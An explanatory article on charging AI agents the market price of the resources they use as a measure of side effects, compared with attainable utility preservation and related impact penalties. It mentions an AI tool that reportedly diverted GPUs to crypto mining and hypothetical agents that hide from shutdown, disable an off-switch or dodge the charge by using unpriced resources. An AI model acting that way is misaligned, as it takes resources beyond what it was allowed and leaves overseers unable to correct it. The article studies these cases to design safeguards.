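# Market prices as a measure of what an AI agent costs other people

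## The problem of measuring what an agent costs other people

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Most of those actions use limited resources, such as computing time, electricity, land and human labour, so an hour or an acre that goes to the agent does not go to someone else. Adding up the market prices of everything the agent uses gives one measure of that loss. This relies on the economic argument that, in a competitive market, the price of a resource equals the value that the last unit would have had for its next-best user. The idea draws on three fields rather than a single founding paper: welfare economics (the study of how well an economy serves the people in it), mechanism design (the study of rules for dealing with self-interested parties), and AI safety research on limiting an agent's unwanted effects.

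Suppose a retailer sets an agent to move its stock between two cities before a holiday weekend. The agent rents computing hours from a shared pool to plan the routes, draws electricity for a fleet of vans and books warehouse space near the port. A university laboratory wants some of the same computing hours, and a food bank wants some of the warehouse space. The agent works to raise its reward, a number that its designers calculate from the results. Here the reward depends only on whether the stock arrives on time, not on how the agent's choices affect the laboratory or the food bank. The agent will therefore book the whole warehouse instead of a corner of it if doing so raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point.

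*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the general problem with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. Breaking the vase is a side effect, an effect that the task did not require. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalise breaking it, but nobody can list everything in a room that the robot might damage, from electrical sockets to the walls. An agent rewarded for only one part of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

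Agents have already taken resources in this way. Tom's Hardware, in *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, reported on an agent that diverted processing capacity to mining cryptocurrency without instructions to do so in any task prompt. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, lists harm to public services and shared resources separately from financial and physical harm.

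### Why physical change is a poor guide

An impact measure scores how much an agent's action changes the world or other people's prospects. Designers usually subtract it from the agent's reward. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gave the standard template, U = u − μR, where u scores the agent's assigned goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight. This is appealing because a good R would cover harms the designer never thought of. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such proposals, divides measuring impact into choosing a default world for comparison, measuring the distance from it, and predicting which changes the agent's action will cause.

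Physical change is a poor measure of the distance, though it is the obvious one. Every action moves atoms, and the effects keep spreading. Armstrong and Levinstein observed that it matters a great deal whether an AI kills everyone, but little whether the US president's atoms sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. Naiff and Goel retold a more extreme version, in which an agent's activity tips the Earth very slightly off balance and the orbits of the planets shift within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, the death of every human being is trivial compared with that shift.

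Everyday physical units are only slightly better than atoms. Using a kilowatt-hour at three in the morning on a windy night, when turbines would otherwise stand idle, takes almost nothing from other people. Using the same kilowatt-hour during an evening heatwave may mean less air conditioning for someone else. The meter records one kilowatt-hour in both cases. Measures based on information theory have a similar problem. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of control, since the agent can only press it or not.

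The two kilowatt-hours differ in who else wanted them and how badly. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), an agent can avoid negative side effects only if it understands the value of everything around it relative to its objective, including the things its reward leaves out. That is a lot to know, and prices are tempting because buyers and sellers have already condensed some of it into numbers that an agent can look up.

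### From side effects to externalities

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to third parties that the person causing it neither pays for nor is paid for. In *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, Helbling (2010) gave the example of people living near a factory smokestack, who have a worse quality of life and higher medical bills. The factory pays for its inputs but not for these harms, so its costs are lower than the costs to society and it produces too much.

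The historical link between this idea and AI safety is a brief remark by Amodei and colleagues. They wrote that avoiding side effects stands in for what people really care about, which is that an agent should not impose negative externalities. If a side effect pleases everyone, the agent has no reason to prevent it. A good impact measure should therefore track negative externalities rather than change in general. A measure of change would penalise a robot for mending a broken window on its way across the room, while a measure of negative externalities would not. Amodei and colleagues wanted agents that understand the interests of everyone affected, though they judged practical systems of that kind to be a long way off. They did not propose using prices.

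Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) built directly on the remark in *Be Considerate*. They noted that some recent side-effect methods looked only at the agent's own future abilities. One of these is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. *Be Considerate* instead adds to the agent's reward the returns that others could expect after it has finished, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that runs from selfish to selfless. One of its cases is close to the warehouse. An agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around all shift, long after it has stopped needing it, while other agents wait. When its reward includes theirs, the agent has to weigh the effort of returning the tool against their delay. The method depends on a probability distribution over what the others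 value, which a designer can write down far more easily for a small simulated workshop than for a port.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, applied the economic concept of externalities to AI systems in general. They separated direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. The retailer's agent may be perfectly aligned in the direct sense. Korinek and Balwit accept some negative externalities, because a system that does some harm may do enough good to justify it. Weighing the harm against the good is easier when both are measured in the same unit, and money is the obvious candidate. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes a related kind of accounting inside a single AI system, in which a module that interferes with other modules bears the consequences through its own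 allocation of resources.

### Opportunity cost, market price and baseline

The retailer's agent affected the laboratory and the food bank mostly by using things they could have used, which is different from harming them with smoke. Their loss is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use given up when a resource is used. A family that keeps old boxes in a spare room gives up the rent a lodger would have paid, even though it never gets a bill.

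A market price is the amount of money for which buyers and sellers currently trade one unit of something, such as $3 for a box of strawberries. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, tells officials to value goods at their opportunity cost and to start from market prices. For a power project, that means the price of the land and the wages of the engineers. The government therefore already estimates what its projects cost society in much the way that a price-based measure would estimate what an agent costs other people. But the manual treats prices only as a starting point, because they can mislead where suppliers have market power or where externalities exist.

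Opportunity cost and externality are easy to confuse. If the retailer pays the going rate for the warehouse, it compensates the owner, and an economist would not ordinarily call the booking an externality. The booking still has an opportunity cost, which appears on the retailer's invoice. But the invoice is not part of the agent's reward, so the agent chooses as if a $3 pallet space were free.

A loss is measured against a baseline, the imagined situation it is compared with. A commuter who blames roadworks for a twenty-minute delay is comparing the trip with the same trip on a clear road. Choosing a baseline for AI agents has proved difficult. Amodei and colleagues observed that if the baseline is the starting state of the world, an agent would resist every change, including changes that other people make. If the baseline is what happens when the agent stops, stopping can itself have effects,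 as when a robot carrying a heavy box lets go of it. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world with one in which nobody had successfully switched the AI on. Naiff and Goel objected that a baseline in which the agent never acted gives it a reason to reverse its own earlier effects, even when reversing them does harm.

Economists' baselines have a similar form. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), describes an ideal analysis as one that compares the whole economy in equilibrium with and without a regulation. A measure based on prices needs much less information. Its baseline is the same market with the agent's units back on sale, and nobody has to forecast the rest of the world, because the price already reflects what the next buyer would pay. However, the measure misses every effect that does not come through the resources on the agent's list.

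### The price charge

The price charge is the market price of each resource times the quantity the agent uses, summed and counted against the agent. In symbols:

R′(a) = R(a) − λ · Σᵢ pᵢ qᵢ(a)

Here a is a plan the agent might carry out, and R(a) is the reward for the task alone. The plan uses an amount qᵢ(a) of resource i, and pᵢ is the market price of one unit. The sum Σᵢ pᵢ qᵢ(a) over all resources is the price charge in dollars. The weight λ converts dollars into units of reward, and R′(a) is the reward that remains after the charge is subtracted. The formula is Armstrong and Levinstein's template with the price charge in place of the general penalty.

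Take a shared pool of 100 computing hours. If other users have Q of those hours, they value one more at P(Q) = 12 − 0.1Q dollars, a relationship that economists call a demand price. When the others have all 100, the price is $2, and an agent that takes only an hour or two hardly disturbs it. Let electricity cost $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and a pallet space in the warehouse $3 per day. The agent has two plans for moving the stock:

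| | Sprawling plan | Compact plan |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 100 | 99 |
| Computing, at $2 an hour | 2 hours: $4 | 1 hour: $2 |
| Electricity, at $0.20 per kWh | 40 kWh: $8 | 20 kWh: $4 |
| Warehouse, at $3 per pallet-day | 10 pallet-days: $30 | 2 pallet-days: $6 |
| Price charge | $42 | $12 |
| Reward after the charge, with λ = 1 | 58 | 87 |

With no charge, the sprawling plan scores one point higher. Any λ above one thirtieth of a point per dollar reverses the choice. When the task reward is in dollars, λ = 1 means that the agent takes another unit only if the unit adds more to the reward than it costs. When the reward is an arbitrary score, somebody has to pick the weight λ without guidance from economics. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, with formal guarantees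 on how often violations occur.

The $42 price charge can also be used only as a measurement. An auditor might work it out after the weekend and print it in a report without the agent ever receiving it. If the figure is wrong, it misleads the report's readers. Once designers subtract it from the reward, it becomes an incentive, and accuracy matters far more because the agent now gains from anything that makes the number smaller. The agent can reduce it by using fewer pallet-days, or by stacking the goods on a public pavement that nobody charges for.

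An incentive can also discourage useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examined language-model agents that do favours for one another that harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer requests overall (70.5% instead of 77.5%), and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same margin. Results from a separate test, in which an automatic check reported errors further down the line, suggested that agents could keep helping while choosing safer ways to do it. Favours in software work are very different from renting warehouses, but the result is some reason to think that showing an agent the measurement may achieve part of what an incentive does while reducing cooperation less.

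### Three conditions

Even in a competitive market, the price charge is a sound measure of what others lose only under three conditions.

Market prices can measure what an agent costs other people only if the resource it uses has a price, as warehouse floor space does. A caller can't look up a price for a minute of an emergency dispatcher's attention, so an agent that ties up the line with automated calls would owe nothing under this measure.

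The market price measures what an agent costs other people only if the agent is a price-taker, meaning a buyer or seller too small for its own trades to change the price. If an agent takes 40 of the 100 computing hours, 60 are left for everyone else, and the price rises from $2 to $6. Neither price correctly measures the cost to other people for all 40 hours.

For market prices to measure loss, willingness to pay must be an acceptable scale. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to have something, so it depends on how much money that person has. Standard cost-benefit analysis uses this scale, and EPA guidance (2024) measures gains and losses by what individuals would pay or would accept in compensation. Some of those who lose cannot pay at all. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions.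 The fuel spent reflects how much weight the agent gives the animals, which have no means of bidding themselves. The food bank can bid, but if it can offer only $1 a day for a pallet space that trades at $3, the price is the same whether or not it wants the space.

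## Why a competitive price can equal the loss to others

The price of a computing hour comes very close to what other people lose when the agent uses one, provided all three conditions hold for the pool of 100 hours: the hours have a price, the agent buys very few of them, and dollars are an acceptable way to add up what different people lose. This is because trade should bring the price to what the last hour is worth to everyone else.

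### What the last hour is worth

Let V(S) be the greatest total value, in dollars, that other people can get from a stock of S hours. The word "greatest" matters, because the same hours produce more or less value depending on who has them. The demand price P(Q) = 12 − 0.1Q is enough to calculate V. The first hour is worth almost $12 to whoever wants it most, the fiftieth about $7 and the hundredth about $2. Adding up all the hours gives

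V(S) = 12S − 0.05S²

Other people get $700 of value when they have all 100 hours and $697.95 when they have 99. So an agent that takes one hour costs them $2.05, and the price charge for that hour is $2.

The slope of V at S is 12 − 0.1S, which is the demand price again. Economists call this slope the shadow price: the value of one more unit of a limited resource, calculated from an optimization and not observed in a market. If the agent takes x hours, the others lose

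V(S) − V(S − x) = P(S)·x + 0.05x²

The first term is the price charge and the second is its error. For one hour the error is five cents on a charge of $2, and for half an hour it is just over one cent on a charge of $1. The error grows with the square of x, so it is negligible for small purchases but serious for large ones.

*Policy Reform, Shadow Prices, and Market Prices* (Drèze and Stern, 1990) gives the general version of this definition. V* is the highest social welfare a planner can reach with given public supplies. The shadow price of a good is the increase in V* when one more unit becomes available. It follows that a small public project raises welfare if and only if it makes a profit at shadow prices. No other set of relative prices has this property. Drèze and Stern warned that the method works only for small projects.

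Their planner may give more weight to some people's gains than to others', but V(S) counts everyone's dollars equally. The economist David Friedman traces this method to Alfred Marshall and defends it only as better than the alternatives for most purposes.

### How trade brings the price to the slope

A shadow price can be calculated without a market. Suppose the other users are laboratories and film studios, and each group values one more hour at 12 − 0.2q dollars when it already has q hours. Their combined demand equals the pool's. If an administrator gives 60 hours to the studios and 40 to the laboratories, the laboratories would value another hour at $4, while the studios would value another at nothing. The total value is $680, $20 less than the pool could produce. Taking an hour from the laboratories would cost them about $4 and taking one from the studios would cost them about ten cents,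 so no single price could measure both losses.

If the groups can trade, a laboratory will buy an hour from a studio at some price between zero and $4, and both will gain. They will keep trading until each group has 50 hours and values one more at $2.

The same reasoning works for any number of buyers. Let vᵢ(qᵢ) be the value buyer i gets from qᵢ hours. A buyer who faces a price p keeps buying until the next hour is worth only p, so vᵢ′(qᵢ) = p for every buyer. The division of hours that maximizes total value must also make vᵢ′(qᵢ) the same for everyone, because otherwise moving an hour from one buyer to another would raise the total. As long as each extra hour is worth less to a buyer than the one before, only one division of the 100 hours meets this condition, and the shared value of vᵢ′(qᵢ) is V′(100). The market price is therefore $2, the same as the shadow price.

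Trade also determines who gives up an hour to the agent. When the agent's bid raises the price from $2.00 to $2.10, the user who drops out valued the hour at between those two prices. An agent that seizes a machine may take the hour from someone who values it far more. The agent that diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency could have interrupted any job that was running. If that job was worth $11 an hour, the loss is $11, unless its owner can quickly buy a replacement hour for about $2.

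### Goods that somebody can make more of

The pool has a fixed size, but a power station can burn more gas when demand rises. *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects* (Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger, 2011) showed how to value an input in this case. Some of what a project buys comes from other buyers who cut back, and the rest from suppliers who produce more. The units that other buyers give up are worth their demand price, the most those buyers would have paid. The newly produced units cost their supply price, the least a supplier would accept for making them.

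The retailer's sprawling plan needed 40 kilowatt-hours for its vans. Suppose households give up 10 and a gas-fired power station generates the other 30. At a price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the households stop using electricity that was worth about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour to them. The power station increases its output until one more kilowatt-hour costs it $0.20 in fuel, labour and wear. The households' loss and the power station's costs total $8, the same as the charge for 40 kilowatt-hours at the market price.

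Burning the extra gas imposes a loss on other people only because they could have used it. A glassworks might have bought it, and in a competitive gas market the price equals what the gas was worth to the glassworks. The same applies to the power station's engineers. Makowski and Ostroy (1992) make the general point in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism* that under perfect competition, a firm's total costs measure the opportunity cost of the resources it employs, and its wage bill measures what its workers could have produced elsewhere. The price of electricity therefore includes losses in markets the agent never enters.

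This works neatly only if buyers and sellers face the same price. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a good that costs $90 before a 15% sales tax and $103.50 after it. If three quarters of a project's purchase comes from new production and one quarter from other buyers, the cost per unit is

0.75 × $90 + 0.25 × $103.50 = $93.375

A designer who used the price before tax would charge the agent too little, and one who used the price including tax would charge it too much. The right figure depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to the price, which the designer can't learn from a price list. Jenkins and colleagues admit that a market with no such distortions would be hard to find, although the tax in their example changes the answer by only a few dollars.

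### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem extends the argument from a single pool to a whole economy. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given and buys and sells what suits them best, and every market clears. According to the theorem, such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning no feasible rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

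The proof starts with a rearrangement that would make one laboratory better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, the new bundle of goods for the laboratory must cost more than the laboratory can afford, because otherwise it would have bought that bundle already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because people who always want a little more of something spend all their money. The new bundles together must therefore cost more than the old ones. But firms were already producing the most valuable output they could at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the new bundles.

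In its usual textbook form the theorem assumes four things:

- Markets are complete, so everything people care about has a price.
- Everyone is a price-taker.
- There are no externalities.
- Buyers and sellers have adequate information about what they are trading.

The economist Michael Mandler notes that the version proved by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu in 1951 looks almost free of assumptions, since it requires only that people's preferences are consistent and never fully satisfied. Most of the demanding conditions are part of the definition of a competitive equilibrium, so the proof doesn't need to list them. Mandler also found that when firms have to discover information for themselves, efficiency further requires that people dislike risk and start from the same beliefs about how likely different outcomes are.

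The theorem is useful for the price charge because it rules out gains that nobody has taken. If an idle hour could have gone to someone who valued it at $4, the $2 price would understate what the agent took from the best available use. Drèze and Stern list the usual reasons why market prices and shadow prices differ, including taxes, price controls, quantity limits, tariffs and industries with only a few sellers. They add the distribution of income, which the theorem leaves out. In their view, even a perfectly competitive market gives the wrong prices if that distribution is wrong by the planner's ethical standard.

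Price-taking can also be an imposed rule. Makowski and Ostroy recount the proposal of Oskar Lange, an economist who wanted to combine socialism with market prices, that a planning board require the managers of state enterprises to treat its prices as fixed. Many of those enterprises would have been large enough to move prices. Makowski and Ostroy accept that the result is efficient if everyone follows the rule, but object that the theory gives managers no reason to follow it or to report honestly. A designer who subtracts a price charge from an AI agent's reward is doing something similar to Lange's board. The designer controls the agent's reward more closely than the board could control a manager's ambitions, but the agent still gains if it can push down the prices it is charged.

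### Gross loss and net loss

The $2.05 is a gross loss. It counts the value of the computing that other people give up when the agent buys the hour, but not the money that some of them receive for it.

Suppose one company owns the pool, has no running costs and sells every hour at the going price. The agent's purchase raises that price from $2.00 to $2.10. The table compares this with a case where the agent takes the hour without paying and the company sells the other 99 at $2.10.

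| Change for | Agent buys one hour | Agent takes one hour without paying |
|---|---|---|
| Other users | −$9.95 | −$9.95 |
| The pool's owner | +$10.00 | +$7.90 |
| Everyone except the agent | +$0.05 | −$2.05 |

The users lose $9.95, mostly because they pay the owner ten cents more for each of the 99 hours they still buy. After the agent pays for its hour, everyone else combined is five cents better off than before. Jenkins and colleagues found the same pattern for any project that buys enough of an input in an undistorted market to raise the input's price. Sellers gain more than the other buyers lose, so the project pays slightly more than the gross cost of what it uses.

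In the limiting case, where the agent is too small to move the price, the five cents disappears too. Under Makowski and Ostroy's definition of perfect competition, a trader's partners all have perfect substitutes for trading with him, so they would be no better or worse off if he left the market. By that reasoning, a small agent that pays its bills has no net effect on the people it trades with, though its price charge for the hour is still $2.

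Calling the charge "impact" could therefore mislead readers. In the earlier example, the sprawling plan had a price charge of $42. It is more accurate to say that the plan displaced about $42 worth of other uses than that the agent had an impact of $42. Readers could take the second description to mean that other people ended the weekend $42 poorer, which isn't true of them as a group if the retailer paid for everything.

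The gross figure is still the right one for judging whether the plan was worthwhile, because computing that adds $1 to the retailer's results and displaces $2 of research is a waste whoever gets the money. That figure needs to be subtracted from the agent's reward because the reward leaves out the invoice. If the reward were profit after expenses, the $42 would already be deducted, and subtracting the charge again would count it twice.

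Netting gains against losses can also hide who loses. Jenkins and colleagues add up dollars regardless of who receives them, on the grounds that a net gain means the winners could compensate the losers. But Drèze and Stern argue that hypothetical compensation is irrelevant if nobody will pay it. The pool's owner has no reason to send $9.95 back to the laboratories and studios. An auditor who reported only the five-cent gain, or only the $2 charge, would miss almost everything that happened to the laboratories and studios.

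### Prices as summaries of scattered knowledge

A designer who uses the price charge needs to know only the market price, not the formula for P(Q) or even that the laboratories exist. This applies Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts needed to use resources well never exist in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are leaving half empty, and an estate agent knows which building is about to become vacant. Most of that knowledge is too local and short-lived for a central authority to collect.

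Hayek's example was tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for it, or a source of supply disappears. People who use tin don't need to know which happened. They see the price go up and use less, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices then change as well. Hardly any of the people who adjust know the original cause.

An agent with a price list therefore doesn't need the estimates of other people's values that *Be Considerate* relies on. But the list doesn't show who loses the hour, so the agent can't use it to spare a particular hospital or school.

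However, Hayek was defending something less exact than a measurement. He wrote that a decision-maker can rely on such numbers in "any small change", a restriction that Drèze and Stern later made precise. He also thought that price adjustments were probably never perfect, and he admired how tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction" without anyone giving an order. A price that is 30% too low can still have that effect, because it rises when tin becomes scarcer, but it understates what an agent costs other people by 30%.

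Hayek also noted that prices do this less well as they become more rigid. Many households pay the same rate for electricity at all hours, so a charge based on that rate would be the same on a windy night as on an evening during a heatwave. He complained that official statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. A designer who puts one annual average price for "computing" on the agent's list makes the same mistake, even if market prices reflected those differences.

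### Whether anyone can observe a cost

The economist James Buchanan doubted that an outsider can measure a cost. In *Cost and Choice* (1969), he argued that the cost of a choice is the value the chooser places on the best alternative at the moment of choosing. He began with the reader's decision to read his preface. An observer can time the reading and multiply the minutes by the reader's wage, but cannot see how much the reader valued the best alternative. The reader never finds out whether that valuation was right, because the alternative never happens. Cost in this sense cannot fall on anyone except the person who chooses.

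Buchanan accepted that money spent can stand in for this private cost, but only in full competitive equilibrium. People must care only about the money, they must be able to adjust in small steps, and no better opportunity can be available. In his example, someone considering buying a foxhound for $100 could put the same money into something he values at $115, so the cost that affects his decision is $115.

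Much of this objection doesn't apply to the price charge, because the charge is meant to measure what other people lose, not what the agent gives up by choosing one plan over another. Buchanan had a separate category for losses that follow from a decision, and he said these can fall on people who had no part in it. He also described the textbook version of opportunity cost, which relies on market prices, as the value of alternatives "as judged by others". He meant that as a criticism of using it to explain choices, but it is a good description of what an impact measure needs.

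Other people's valuations are just as private as the agent's, so part of the objection remains, but their choices put limits on what those valuations could be. If a studio buys an hour at $2.00 and gives it up when the price reaches $2.10, the studio valued the hour at somewhere between those amounts at the time. The limits are narrow because the price moved so little and the studio was free to respond.

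Those limits can disappear when the market is not in equilibrium. Suppose the owner fixes the price at $2 but has only 80 hours to sell. Other users now want more hours than they can get. Even if the hours go to those who value them most, the last one is worth $4, so the price charge is half of the true loss. If the owner instead gives hours to whoever is first in the queue, the agent might displace a user who values an hour at anything from $2 to almost $12. Buchanan's warning then applies in full, because the price no longer shows what anyone would have paid for the hour the agent took.

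Labour raises a further difficulty, because people care about more than their pay. Buchanan asked what it costs to recruit soldiers. If the army pays everyone the wage needed to attract the last recruit, its total spending overstates the cost, since many of the others would have joined for less. Their civilian earnings are not a reliable guide either, because some recruits like army life and others hate it. These problems matter little for the last recruit, who is close to indifferent about joining at that wage. Likewise, an agent that hires one extra van driver for a weekend can treat the wage as a reasonable measure of the cost to the driver. But Buchanan pointed out that this reasoning depends on voluntary contracts, and a conscript's potential civilian earnings don't reflect how much he minds being in the army.

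His most awkward point for the price charge is that the theory assumes people adjust until price equals marginal value, so the theory is not evidence that they have. An auditor who wants to know whether $2 was the right charge has no separate measure of what the hour was worth. The auditor can look for signs that people were unable to adjust, such as a waiting list for the pool, or machines standing idle while researchers ask for more time.

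## How the price charge compares with attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures an agent's impact by what the agent itself could still achieve, without using market prices. Alexander Turner proposed it in the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gave it the form that later work builds on.

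The 2018 post relied partly on opportunity cost. If an agent commits a lot of resources to one goal, it can't use them for others, and Turner counted that loss as an impact. An agent that makes one paperclip can still do almost anything else with its remaining energy, but one that turns the planet into paperclips never gets the energy back. The price charge rests on similar reasoning, but it counts the uses other people had for the resources, while AUP counts the other goals the agent could have pursued.

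### The AUP penalty

AUP starts from the assumption that designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong reward. Suppose they notice that a factory robot is pursuing the wrong goal and correct its reward. The correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked the equipment it needs for the right goal. The designers can't tell the robot the right goal in advance, but a robot that stays able to pursue many different goals can probably still pursue the right one.

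The designers therefore choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. For each one, the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues define:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

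SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The penalty adds up how far the action moves the agent's prospects for each auxiliary goal, in either direction. Dividing by the scale removes the arbitrary units, since doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale. The weight λ therefore multiplies a unitless ratio, whereas in the price charge it converts dollars into reward. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the main reward might be.

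If the penalty's weight, λ, is too high, the agent won't do its task. In the test worlds for attainable utility preservation, reaching the goal ends the episode, and after that the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the whole scale it is divided by, so a reward of 1 becomes 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

### Ten computing hours

Suppose an agent has 10 computing hours and is considering a plan that would use up 4 of them. One auxiliary goal yields 1 unit of reward per hour, and another yields 3 units per hour. To keep the arithmetic simple, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

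| | Goal that values an hour at 1 | Goal that values an hour at 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, 10 hours left | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Burn 4 hours, 6 left | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Absolute change | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The penalty is 16, the scale is 40 and the ratio is 0.4. At $2 an hour, the price charge is $8. (If the hours could have gone to the other users of the shared pool, their exact loss would be $8.80.)

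The two measures agree when the auxiliary goal is to earn money by selling the hours. The agent could earn $20 from 10 hours and $12 from 6, so the unscaled AUP penalty is $8. For resources that an agent holds and uses up, the price charge is in effect an AUP penalty whose only auxiliary goal is to earn money by selling them.

The two measures also differ because attainable utility preservation scales its penalty. In this example the scaled penalty is the share of its own hours that the agent burns, whatever the auxiliary goals are worth. If the agent held 1,000 hours and burned 4, the scaled penalty would fall to 0.004. The price charge would still be $8, and a laboratory that wanted those 4 hours would be just as badly off. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. If the mild action burns one hour, its penalty is 4, and the scaled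 penalty for burning 4 hours is 4 however many hours the agent started with. The 2018 post used a similar unit, the impact of spending a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip.

Suppose the agent burns nothing and repairs a broken server, so that it has 14 hours instead of 10. Its prospects for the two goals rise to 14 and 42. The AUP penalty is 16 again, because the formula takes absolute values. If the price charge credits resources that the agent adds, it changes sign and becomes −$8.

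The agent could also get 4 more hours by buying them from the pool and keeping them. AUP again gives 16. Other people now have 4 fewer hours, so the price charge is +$8. AUP gives the same figure whether the agent gained the hours through a repair or by leaving other people with fewer, which is a serious gap in a measure of what an agent costs other people.

### Whose options count

Turner considered defining impact by what humanity could attain, but in the 2018 post he called this "pretty complicated" and reported that using the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy gave more desirable behaviour. The proxy works well when the agent and other people depend on the same things. If a robot spills paint on a factory floor, any goal that needs a clean floor becomes harder for both the robot and the workers. Turner also speculated that a common "currency of power" underlies most goals, which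 would explain why the exact choice of auxiliary goals might not matter much.

The agent's options can also differ from other people's. Suppose the retailer's agent parks its vans across the food bank's loading bay. If none of the agent's auxiliary goals involves the bay, its Q-values hardly change, yet the food bank loses a day's deliveries. The price charge would count that loss only if the bay were on the list of priced resources. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how neural networks could learn to care for someone, points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. The paper's alternative prioritizes a limit on harm to whoever receives the care.

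Some recent proposals measure people's options directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that rewards an AI system for increasing human power, meaning people's ability to pursue diverse goals. The objective is averse to inequality, so it depends on how power is distributed as well as on the total. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a similar measure that allows for people's limited rationality, their beliefs and the social norms they follow, but leaves out the power that individuals have over one another. Such measures come closer than AUP to the purpose of the price charge, and they don't depend on how much money people have. However, Heitzig and Potham calculate theirs from a model of the world that somebody has to supply.

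### Doing nothing as the baseline

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which is called the stepwise inaction baseline. This avoids the known problems with comparing against the starting state or against what would have happened if the agent had never acted. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates those problems with two conveyor belts. One belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and an agent judged against the starting state has a reason to take the dish away.

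The other belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under that baseline the agent can collect its reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise comparison removes both incentives because it penalises each action once, when the agent takes it.

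Krakovna and colleagues combined this baseline with their own measure, relative reachability, which is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach every possible state of the world. They also showed that relative reachability and AUP share a general form:

d = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(now))

For relative reachability, x runs over states, Vₓ is how easily the agent can reach state x, and f counts only losses. For AUP, x runs over auxiliary goals and f takes the absolute value. The price charge fits the same form if x runs over resources, Vₓ is the quantity of x left for other people, and wₓ is its price. If the charge credits gains, f leaves the difference unchanged.

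The stepwise baseline also has a weakness, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a door. An agent has to open the door to leave a house and go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the penalty is based on a forecast of the effects of opening the door, the agent incurs it on opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent can walk away without a further penalty. The paper therefore recommends comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start, but that baseline gave the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

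The price charge avoids this choice because it doesn't require predicting what the sushi customer or the wind will do. As a result, though, the agent pays nothing for leaving the door open.

### Gains and the off-switch

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable, which they acknowledge seems odd at first, because its designers have to be able to correct it. Suppose an agent expects its designers to shut it down if it does nothing. If it hides, it keeps its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, so each Q-value is higher than it would be after shutdown. A penalty on absolute change would therefore be large if the agent hid, whereas a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

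The price charge offers no such protection. Disabling an off-switch or guessing an administrator's password uses almost no electricity, so either could give an agent far more power over other people at a price charge close to zero. An agent that buys a thousand servers does pay for them, but at the same price per server as a hospital would.

AUP's penalty for gains also has a drawback. If an agent uses up 4 hours and later restores 4 by repairing a server, its two unscaled penalties add up to 32. A price charge that credits gains comes to zero, which is better if the same people lose and then regain the hours. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but averages only the negative changes. An agent trained that way could repair the server without a penalty, but AUP's penalty for avoiding shutdown would no longer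 apply either.

### The gridworld experiments of 2019

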